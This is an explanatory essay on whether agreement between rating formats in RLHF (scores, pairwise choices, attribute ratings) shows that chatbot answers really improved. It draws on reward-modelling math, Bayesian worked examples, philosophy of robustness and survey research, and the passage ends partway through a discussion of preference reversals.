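# Agreement across rating formats as evidence that human feedback measures real quality

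## The claim to be tested: what the formats are and what it means for them to agree

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge answers, and the company adjusts the chatbot to produce more of what the raters liked. RLHF matters most for tasks without a correct answer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about a goldfish. No test can settle which one is better, so developers ask people.

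When people's scores for a chatbot's answers rise, the answers may have improved, or training may have raised the scores for some other reason, such as the way the company asked for them. Many developers therefore also ask in a second way. People can score each answer, choose between two, or rate several qualities separately, and each of these methods is called an elicitation format. If a chatbot was trained on scores and people also choose its answers over older ones, developers often infer that it learned real quality rather than a quirk of the scoring form.

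Suppose a company trains its chatbot on ratings from 1 to 7. The mean score rises from 5.0 to 5.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the company wants to know whether the answers are better. The gain is a third of a standard deviation, so if scores followed a bell curve, a randomly picked new answer would outscore a randomly picked old one about 59% of the time. Gains of this size are common. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 60 published improvements on benchmarks scored by a language model and found a median gain of 0.28 points on a 0–5 scale. The company's gain is equivalent to 0.33 points on that scale.

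### One prompt in three formats

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many language models. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. Answer A reads "Jacob Zuma", which is out of date. Answer B names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The user prefers B. The table below shows this real choice alongside invented scores.

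| Format | Question to the rater | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | 2 | 6 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which answer is better? | | chosen |
| Multi-attribute rating | How accurate is it, from 1 to 7? | 1 | 7 |
| | How clear is it, from 1 to 7? | 7 | 5 |

The Likert rating gives a size as well as an order: B is four points ahead. The comparison gives only the order. The multi-attribute rating shows where the difference lies, since A is the clearer answer and loses on accuracy. (The psychologist Rensis Likert introduced his scale in 1932 for surveys that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Machine-learning researchers use the name for almost any short ordered scale, and Lambert applies it to graded comparisons too.)

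Formats with the same name can differ in their details. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, let raters call two answers equal. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, offered six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They left out a tie option because they wanted raters to look harder at small differences.

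A second format also requires asking raters a second question. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports both mean Likert scores and pairwise win rates, but the win rates come from comparing the same Likert scores. No human or AI rater chose between two answers. The two results are therefore almost certain to resemble each other, and their agreement is no evidence about whether the formats agree.

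### From judgments to a training signal

People cannot judge every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict human judgments. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number, the reward r.

A reward model trained on ratings learns by minimizing squared error. If a rater gave an answer 6 and the model predicts 5, the penalty is 1; if it predicts 3, the penalty is 9. When raters score several attributes, the model outputs one number for each, and each number has its own penalty. Wang and colleagues did this for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

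Comparisons contain no score to predict. Developers therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two hidden scores into the chance that one item beats the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) for each pair. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore reveal only relative rewards. A company with only comparison data could report how often new answers beat old ones, but not a rise "from 5.0 to 5.4".

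For many purposes, the order of the answers is enough. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because its job is to pick out the good ones. The choice of loss may then matter less than one would expect. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on the same prompts and answers. The one trained on helpfulness ratings picked the better of two answers in 93.0% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 91.5% to 92.7% for those trained from scratch on comparisons.

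The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example with four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection yields 0.90, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Both methods favour whatever raises the reward, whether or not it improves quality.

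### What goes into a judgment

A simple model splits a score into four parts:

score = quality + format effect + rater effect + noise

A rating can be split into quality, a format effect, a rater effect and noise. Quality is a property of the answer. The format effect is what the way of asking adds to the rating or takes away from it. The rater effect covers habits such as severity, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) treats as a property of the rater, separate from the quality of the work and the difficulty of the task. Noise is whatever would change if the same person judged the same answer again. Educational testing has used such splits for decades. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that generalizability theory divides the single error term of classical test theory among raters, test items and occasions.

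A format effect that adds the same half point to every answer cancels when one subtracts the old mean from the new. A format effect distorts the comparison only if it differs between answers. Suppose training made the chatbot's answers longer, and people give long answers 0.3 points more when scoring them one at a time than they would when seeing two side by side. Then 0.3 of the company's 0.4-point gain is a format artifact, a difference in scores caused by the rating format rather than the quality of the answers. That leaves only 0.1 points for quality, and less if the second batch of raters were more lenient.

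Some of these terms cancel out in a comparison. A harsh rater who takes a point off both answers still chooses the same one. A thumbs-up, by contrast, can mean different things to different people, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. They treat quality as a hidden value that can be inferred only from ratings and comparisons.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, turn that idea into a single model of both formats. Each item has one hidden score. A comparison depends on the gap between two items' scores, and a rating depends on the gap between an item's score and a threshold that all ratings share. This is close to a mathematical statement of what developers assume when they trust agreement across formats, because the model does not allow the effect of format to vary from answer to answer. Fageot and colleagues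 used synthetic data to test how well the method recovers scores, so those tests cannot show that human raters have one such score in mind.

Ratings also depend on more than these four terms. Anand adds terms for the prompt and for interactions, such as a judge who is harsh on one system. Using AI judges and a general 0–5 scoring guide, he found that differences between systems made up only 4% to 5% of the variation in scores on two well-known chatbot benchmarks. On one of them, he then kept the prompts but switched to the benchmark's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and some reference answers. On matched material, the share rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. So the format can make a real difference easier or harder to detect, as well as create a false one.

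### Three kinds of agreement

Rating formats can agree about single outputs, the ranking of systems, or the gain from training, and agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others.

The disagreement is easiest to see on single outputs. Bansal and colleagues had people score answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, choose between pairs of the same answers. Over 500 pairs, the order implied by the scores matched the choice in only 40.6%. Most of the mismatches came from ties. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats gave the same winner in 27% of pairs and opposite winners in 14%, so when both gave a winner, they agreed about two times in three.

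Wang and colleagues report much stronger agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But their raters scored both answers and then chose between them within one task, and someone who has just given a 4 and a 2 will rarely choose the 2. The researchers also averaged the three closest judgments on each pair and dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. Bansal and colleagues' design is therefore a harder test of whether the formats agree.

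Pairs with a known better answer show what a tie hides. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs in which one answer makes more appropriate use of a user's history. When AI judges scored the answers separately, they rated the right one higher in 63% of pairs, tied the two in 36%, and rated the wrong one higher in about 1%. When they had to choose, they were right in 89% and wrong in 11%. Forcing a choice turned most ties into correct verdicts and some into errors, so when a pair is tied in one format and decided in the other, the decision may reflect finer judgment or a guess.

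A correlation computed across answers to different prompts can overstate this kind of agreement. Landesberg compared an AI judge's scores with stored reference scores on 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall correlation came from both sets of scores being higher on some prompts than on others. Selecting the best of n answers to a prompt depends on the within-prompt correlation.

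Rankings of systems are more forgiving. Suppose chatbots X and Y each answer ten prompts, and raters judge the answers in two formats:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | Y | Y | Y | X | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Chosen | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y | X | X | X | X |

X wins seven prompts to three in both rows, yet the formats give different winners on six of the ten prompts. When systems are close, the formats can also agree on most prompts but rank the systems differently. If X wins 52 of 100 prompts by score and 48 by choice, the ranking flips, although the formats may differ on only four prompts.

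Real data show the first pattern, at least between judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges repeat 4,000 comparisons that people had already voted on. Agreement on single comparisons was weak, with a median kappa of 0.22 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But two of the judges ranked the nine systems almost as the human voters did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. A third judge reached only 0.17, so averaging over many prompts does not bring every judge's ranking close to the human one. *RankJudge* (2026) compared formats rather than judges. It ranked 21 AI judges twice on the same 100 pairs of conversations, once from separate scores and once from direct choices, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.66.

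The makers of the chatbot need the third kind of agreement, agreement on the gain from training. This means ranking the new system against the old one, but the new system was trained to score highly in one format. Ordinary chatbots differ for many reasons unrelated to the rating format. Training on ratings pushes a system towards anything that ratings reward, including effects of the format itself, so two formats could rank a dozen ordinary chatbots alike and still disagree about this one.

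Bansal and colleagues measured such gains with two reward models, one trained on an AI judge's ratings and the other on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 answers from a small 2023 chatbot, and the researchers computed how often the picked answers beat those of a fixed rival. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the unselected chatbot, and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model gained 5.0. Each model outperformed the other in the format it was trained on, but both also improved on the unselected chatbot in the other format, and the ratings-trained model's gain was about the same in both.

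### Three meanings of "real quality"

Even if the formats agree fully on the gain, that doesn't establish what improved. In the weakest sense, real quality is what raters stably prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many judgments don't meet even this standard, because people answer questions they have no view on or make up a preference on the spot. They say a genuine preference tends to last over time, survive a change of wording, predict what the person actually chooses and fit with the person's related attitudes. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmfulness, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

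A more demanding sense is considered judgment, which is what raters would conclude after thinking about the trade-offs. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research in which prompting people to reflect made their stated preferences more stable. Reflection may also change those preferences. For example, a rater who at first likes a warm, fluent answer may mark it down after noticing that it didn't address the question.

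Real quality can also mean success by an outside standard, such as whether code passes its tests or a stated fact is true. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) distinguishes this kind of direct verification from proxy measures derived from human feedback.

The South African example shows that a preference can be consistent across formats and stable over time but still be wrong. If answer A were a confident paragraph about President Zuma, and the rater did not know he had left office, the rater might score A higher than B, choose it over B, and do the same a month later. The formats would agree and the preference would be stable, but A would be wrong by the outside standard, and the rater would reverse the verdict after a minute's checking.

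The makers of the chatbot therefore have to say which meaning they intend before they collect a second set of judgments. They might claim a stable preference: people who choose between old and new answers to the same prompts prefer the new ones, and still do a week later. Comparisons can support or refute that claim, but if the makers mean that the new answers contain fewer factual errors, someone has to check the facts.

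## What a second format can and cannot rule out

Suppose the company whose mean rating rose from 5.0 to 5.4 now shows people an old and a new answer side by side, and most of them choose the new one. The company trained its chatbot on ratings alone, so it treats these choices as extra evidence that the answers improved. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced both the higher ratings and the preference for the new answers.

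### The argument from agreement

In *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Hacking describes how the biologist Richard Skaer settled a similar question. Electron microscope pictures of blood platelets showed small dots, which might have been real structures or artifacts of the microscope. Skaer expected to show that they were artifacts. He mounted slices of platelets on a grid with lettered squares, so that he could find the same bit of cell again, and looked at them with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same squares in the same arrangement, and he changed his mind. One microscope sends electrons through the specimen and the other records light that the specimen re-emits, so the two processes have almost nothing in common. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern.

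The general argument is that when two different methods give the same result, a common cause is more likely than two separate errors that happen to match. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent methods. He notes that if m methods each mislead with probability p and fail independently, all of them mislead with probability p^m. Two methods that each mislead 20% of the time will both mislead 4% of the time, and three will all do so 0.8% of the time.

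The formula fails if the methods are not independent. If a single bias misleads every method in the same 10% of cases, adding more methods cannot bring the chance that they are all wrong below 10%.

Wimsatt's own example of this failure is a set of twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. The models differed in many ways, but almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found that group selection had strong effects. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all of them.

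Rating formats are more like the twelve models than the two microscopes. Whether people score an answer, compare it with another or rate its clarity, they read the same text and form an impression of it, so anything that distorts that impression can affect ratings in every format.

### When a new method adds evidence

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong test. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He tried pollen from other plants, then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion each time. These experiments were far from independent, because they shared the water and most of the set-up. Anything that misled Brown in one would probably have misled him in the next.

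They were still informative, because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open. Other pollen also moved, so the unusual shape of the first plant's pollen could not be the cause. The minerals moved too, which ruled out a life force. Physicists eventually traced the motion to molecules moving in the fluid.

Schupbach draws a general criterion from such cases. Suppose a hypothesis and a rival both explain the results so far. Getting the same result with a new method supports the hypothesis over the rival if the hypothesis strongly predicted that result and the rival strongly predicted its absence. The new method need not differ from the earlier one in any other way.

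By this criterion, the size of a format change doesn't determine how informative it is. Moving from a 1–7 scale to a 1–10 scale could reveal a quirk of the seven-point scale, but it couldn't reveal an effect of judging answers one at a time, which a side-by-side comparison could. Neither change would reveal a preference for confident answers that raters have in every format.

Schupbach also shows that the gain in belief depends on how plausible the rival explanation was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier results, so excluding a rival that nobody took seriously adds very little.

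Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like those on Brownian motion but doubts that it works for many scientific models. Harris argues that a hypothesis has to explain the result it is supposed to support. A person's weight alone does not explain the number on a bathroom scale, because the scale also has to work. Similarly, "the answers are better" does not explain why people prefer them unless people can tell that they are better. If the new chatbot makes fewer factual errors but the raters don't know the facts, the improvement may not show up in any format.

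### Four rivals to real quality

At least four other explanations could account for the company's higher ratings. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Rival | Example | Can a change of format expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Format artifact | People give long answers extra points when they see them one at a time | Yes, if the effect is weaker side by side |
| Shared bias | People favour a confident tone however the company asks | No |
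| The raters' own tastes | These raters enjoy jokes, but most users don't | No, unless the company also changes the raters |
| Chance | The new answers happened to go to lenient raters | Yes, but so can more ratings in the old format |

Whether something counts as a shared bias depends on what the company means by quality. Raters' liking for a confident tone can be part of a stable preference, but it can also make a false claim about accuracy look true.

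Recruiting new raters addresses the original raters' own tastes, which other people don't have, but not a bias that the new raters share. New raters also have no earlier scores to stay consistent with.

Chance is the easiest rival explanation to deal with. Suppose the company had collected only 50 independent ratings for each version. With a standard deviation of 1.2, luck alone would produce a gap of 0.4 points or more, in either direction, about one time in ten. With 1,000 ratings for each version, it would almost never do so. But collecting new judgments on the same answers can reduce only the luck that comes from raters. The prompts may also have happened to suit the new chatbot, and the company needs new prompts to check that.

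### Working the probabilities

Suppose the company uses new raters and many new prompts, so that it can set aside chance and the first raters' tastes as explanations of the higher ratings. Before it sees any comparisons, the company assigns probabilities to the three remaining explanations: 0.50 to real quality, 0.25 to a format artifact and 0.25 to a shared bias.

The calculation then needs the probability of gain transfer under each explanation. Gain transfer means that an improvement from training on one format also appears in another. An improvement in real quality would probably carry over from ratings to comparisons, and so would one that came from a bias affecting both formats, so the probability is set at 0.9 for each. An improvement that came from an artifact of ratings would probably not carry over, so its probability is set at 0.2. These inputs are invented, but the calculation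 shows which of them matter.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result, then divides each product by the total of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For transfer, the total is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.725.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of transfer | Product | After transfer | After no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
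| Format artifact | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Shared bias | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The comparison is a good test for an artifact. If the gain transfers to the second format, the probability that an artifact explains it falls from 25% to about 7%. If it doesn't, the probability rises to 73%, making an artifact the leading explanation.

The second format cannot distinguish real quality from a shared bias, because both explanations predicted the result equally well. Real quality was twice as likely as a shared bias before the comparisons, and it still is afterwards. The probability of a shared bias rose from 0.25 to 0.31 because the artifact became less likely, and the other two explanations divided the probability it lost in proportion to what they already had.

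This limits what the company can learn. Even if an artifact could never carry over to comparisons, so that transfer ruled it out, the probability of real quality would reach only 0.67.

The next table changes the inputs. The first five rows assume that the gain transferred to comparisons, and the last row assumes that it also transferred to a third format with the same chances.

| Case | Real quality | Format artifact | Shared bias |
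|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| The formats are alike, so an artifact transfers with chance 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| The artifact starts at 0.10 and the shared bias at 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Raters often miss real improvements, so quality transfers with chance 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Comparisons weaken the bias, so it transfers with chance 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
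| A third format shares the bias and also shows the gain | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

A company that mainly fears a shared bias learns almost nothing from transfer, since its confidence in real quality rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. It learns even less if raters notice a confident tone more easily than real improvements. Harris's point about the scale implies this situation, which is probably common for factual accuracy.

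The third format raises the probability of real quality from 0.62 to 0.66, and a hundred more formats of the same kind would not raise it above 0.67. A different kind of check can raise it much more. Suppose that after the comparisons the company asks experts to look for factual errors, and that this check has a 0.9 chance of favouring the new answers if they are really better and a 0.2 chance under either rival explanation. If it favours them, the probability of real quality rises from 0.62 to 0.88.

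The example treats each explanation as all or nothing, but in practice a gain can be part quality and part artifact. For instance, the gain from Bansal and colleagues' comparison-trained reward model was less than half as large when people rated answers as when they compared them.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

So far, we have assumed that a new format is worth more than another round of ratings in the same format. This is an instance of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which is that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence does, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that the thesis can fail when we don't know whether our instruments are reliable.

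In their model, an instrument is either reliable and always correct, or unreliable and gives positive reports at random, regardless of the truth. Suppose that an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, that an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time, and that the instrument tests the hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50, one positive report raises it to 0.69. A second positive report raises it to 0.84 if it comes from an independent instrument, but to 0.88 if it comes from the same one. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4% of the time, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

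Bovens and Hartmann prove that the independent instrument is better only if (1 − a)(1 − r) < 1/2. This condition holds whenever an instrument is at least 50% likely to be reliable, so the objection applies only to sources one has reason to distrust.

It also depends on unreliable sources behaving randomly, which format artifacts don't do. If people give long answers extra points on a 1–7 form this week, they will probably do it again next week. The philosopher François Claveau changed the model in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) so that an unreliable source is systematically biased and repeats the same report. With the numbers above, a second report from the same source now leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.69, while one from an independent source still raises it to 0.84. With this change, the thesis holds for sources that are either fully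 independent or fully dependent. Between these extremes, Claveau found that more independence can mean less confirmation, but only when the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found exceptions with much more reliable sources. In one of their examples, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis has two testable consequences. Each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A positive report on one consequence raises the hypothesis's probability from 0.50 to 0.79, but a second positive report from the same source, on the other consequence, lowers it to 0.67. Because both consequences are unlikely to hold even if the hypothesis is true, the second report raises the probability that the source is biased to give positive reports regardless of the truth,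 from 0.39 to 0.67.

Something similar could happen with multi-attribute ratings. If training rarely improves accuracy or clarity, and the same raters report large gains in both, their general enthusiasm for the new answers may explain the ratings better than two separate improvements would. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

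Later models suggest that the exceptions matter less, but don't remove them. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, allow reliable sources to make random errors and biased sources to give some negative reports. In their model, whether to repeat a study or vary it depends on how the ratio of false to true positives differs between biased and reliable sources. Their full article, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, finds that the thesis fails over a considerably smaller area than in the earlier models and holds in most realistic cases, where biased sources are very biased. *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities* finds that the thesis can also fail when imprecise probabilities replace exact ones.

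For the company, this debate matters less than shared bias. A format artifact tends to repeat itself, so Claveau's biased source models it better than a random source does. If an artifact is the main worry, comparisons are therefore a better next step than more ratings. But these models treat independent sources as succeeding or failing separately, so ratings and comparisons that share a bias count as a single source with respect to that bias.

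### How often researchers rely on agreement alone

Comparing a measure with another measure of the same quality tests its convergent validity. Since Campbell and Fiske (1959), psychologists have paired this test with evidence that measures of different qualities can be told apart. Users of language models often check only whether measures of the same quality agree.

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, such as the sentiment of a post. These papers contained 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. For 38 or 39 (the review's figure and text differ by one), the researchers compared the model's output with an existing measure.

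Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind. Desai and colleagues don't say how many of the 28 relied on agreement, but it must be at least 24, because at most four of the 42 lacked a check of convergent validity. About half of all the tasks were therefore validated by agreement alone.

The measures used for comparison were often weak. In eight tasks, researchers compared the language model with an off-the-shelf tool, such as a program that counts emotional words, and in six of them they hadn't checked that the tool worked for their purpose. One comparison with human labels covered 50 of 68,000 posts. Desai and colleagues warn that comparing new measures only with old ones can carry earlier mistakes into future systems.

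That review covers social science, not chatbot training, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same habit among developers of AI judges. Early studies validated these judges mainly by correlating their scores with human scores, even though researchers had often collected the human scores using vague instructions and inconsistent definitions.

The studies changed both the judge and the format. For SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, people looked at five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked AI judges to score one summary at a time, on scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, or to choose between two. If an AI judge disagrees with people, the cause could therefore be the judge or the format, and even if they agree, they may share a bias.

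## How each format distorts judgment, and which formats to combine

The company needs to know how its 1–7 ratings distort judgment, and whether comparisons distort it in the same way, before it picks a second format to use with them.

### Scores given one at a time

A rater who scores single answers has to decide what a 5 means and keep to it. Some people use the whole scale and others stay between 5 and 7, which can affect how answers compare as well as each rater's average. Suppose one rater gives the old answer 3 and the new one 6, while another gives them 6 and 5. The raters disagree about which answer is better, but the new answer's mean score is one point higher because the first rater spreads scores more widely.

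Scores also bunch near the top. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, analysed 3,608 conversations between Amazon Alexa customers and a 2018 chatbot. Customers gave 44% of the conversations the top score of 5. An expert rescored 50 of those conversations and gave 27 a 4 or lower. Amazon studies cited in the paper found that users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them. When an answer already has the top score, improving it cannot raise the score, so bunching can hide a real gain.

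Adding points to a rating scale helps only up to a limit. Wolfert and Kucherenko (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, cite an experiment that randomly assigned people to versions of the same personality scales with two to eleven response options. Four or fewer options often made the scales less precise, and more than six generally brought no improvement.

Items that ask raters to agree or disagree are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. A rater who agrees that "this answer is clear" may also agree that "this answer is confusing". Asking "How clear is this answer?" avoids this problem because there is no statement to agree with, but a tired rater can still give every answer a 6.

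### Ratings and rankings in surveys

Survey researchers have long compared ratings with rankings, in which people put items in order. The 1980 General Social Survey, a large US survey, randomly assigned parents to rank or rate 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Those who ranked picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. The others rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

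Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that rating and ranking put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but implied different relations among the values. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which covers the same experiment, reports a rank correlation of 0.966 between the average ratings and average rankings, with honesty first in both. But in the rankings, self-direction (such as curiosity and good judgement) and conformity (such as obedience and good manners) lay at opposite ends of one dimension. In the ratings, they formed two factors with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly.

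The report suggests that some parents rated everything as important. A ranking prevents this, but it also creates some opposition between values, because a parent who moves obedience up has to move something else down. So neither format obviously gives the true picture.

The evidence on which method is more valid is mixed too. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in the ranked values and 27% in the rated ones, which the report presents as evidence for rankings. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) presented evidence that ratings are more valid. Survey researchers use the term "form-resistant correlation hypothesis" for the assumption that correlations hold when the method changes. Krosnick and Alwin's *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* examined it for ratings and rankings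 of values. For the company, this means that two formats can agree almost perfectly on averages but still differ on whether accurate answers also tend to be clear.

Personality tests raise a similar problem. In a single-statement item, people rate how well a statement such as "I finish what I start" describes them, while in a forced-choice item they choose which of several statements describes them best. With simple scoring, a forced-choice test shows how strong each trait is relative to the person's other traits, so its scores would not match single-statement scores perfectly even if nobody made an error.

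One can work out how large this mismatch should be. Suppose a test covers k traits that vary equally between people, and any two traits have a correlation of ρ. Across people, the correlation between the level of a trait and its level relative to the person's own average is then

√((1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k))

If one test scores five unrelated traits separately and another ranks them against each other, the two sets of scores should correlate at 0.89 when both tests work. If the traits correlate at 0.5 with each other, that figure falls to 0.63. A correlation of 0.63 between the tests could therefore mean that one is faulty, or that both work and measure different things. The same ambiguity arises if some raters score a chatbot's accuracy, clarity and tone while others rank those qualities from best to worst.

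### Choices between two answers

Raters who compare two answers don't have to remember what a score of 5 meant. Wolfert and Kucherenko had 130 people judge videos of a gesturing animated character, both by rating them and by choosing between two, with ties allowed. The two methods gave correlated rankings, but the comparisons were slightly faster and raters agreed more when making them. Wolfert and Kucherenko also cite a study in which people judged from photographs how strong men looked. Scores from the two methods correlated closely, and the comparisons were 67% faster.

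The order of the answers also distorts comparisons. Suppose raters would prefer a new chatbot's answer to an old one's 70% of the time on its merits, but in one pair out of five they pick whichever answer comes first. If the new chatbot's answer always comes first, it wins 76% of pairs, and if it always comes second, it wins 56%. A random order gives 66%. Randomizing stops the order from favouring one chatbot, but the careless choices still pull the result towards 50%.

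Without a tie option, raters have to pick a winner even when two responses seem equally good, and their picks may not be random. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes experiments in which people adjusted pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until both seemed equally good. When the same people later had to choose between the two, they tended to pick the one that was better on the more important dimension.

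Making raters pick a winner can turn a trivial difference into a large win rate. Suppose a company compares its new chatbot with the old one on 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs the answers are equally good, and the new chatbot wins 25 of the other 40. If raters choose at random between equally good answers, the new chatbot wins about 55 pairs in total. If they choose the neater layout, and the new chatbot's is always neater, it wins 85. With a tie option, the company might instead see 25 wins, 15 losses and 60 ties.

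Comparisons record which answer is better, but not by how much. Suppose a chatbot's new answers are rated 0.2 points higher than its old ones on nine prompts and 4 points lower on the tenth. The new answers win 90% of comparisons, although the mean rating falls by 0.22 points. If the tenth answer contains dangerous medical advice, the win rate is badly misleading. Graded choices such as "slightly better" and "much better" recover part of the missing information about the size of the difference.

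### Separate scores for attributes

Raters may mean different things by an overall judgment, which is one reason to ask about attributes separately. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking about each of these leaves less room for such differences.

Scoring each attribute separately takes more time, and a rater's overall impression can still make the scores more alike (the halo effect). The company also has to decide how much each attribute counts. Suppose answer A scores 6 for accuracy and 4 for presentation, while answer B scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, B wins by 5.5 to 5.0. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7, A wins by 5.4 to 4.9. They tie at a weight of 0.6. In an overall rating, each rater applies a weight without stating it. With attribute scores, the company can choose the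 weight and see how much the result depends on it.

A list of attributes can also change what raters notice. A rater scoring accuracy may check a date they would otherwise have skipped, and a quality missing from the list may not count at all.

### Why people reverse their preferences

The distortions so far could change the size of a gain or add noise. Decision researchers have also found that changing the method can reverse which of two options people prefer. To see what their explanations imply for chatbots, suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about a medicine. Answer A is more accurate but is one dense paragraph. Answer B has neat headings but gets a dose wrong.

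**Bets and prices.** In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the "P bet" had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The table shows how often each combination of choice and pricing occurred.

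| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet 83% of the time. When they chose the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they chose the P bet.

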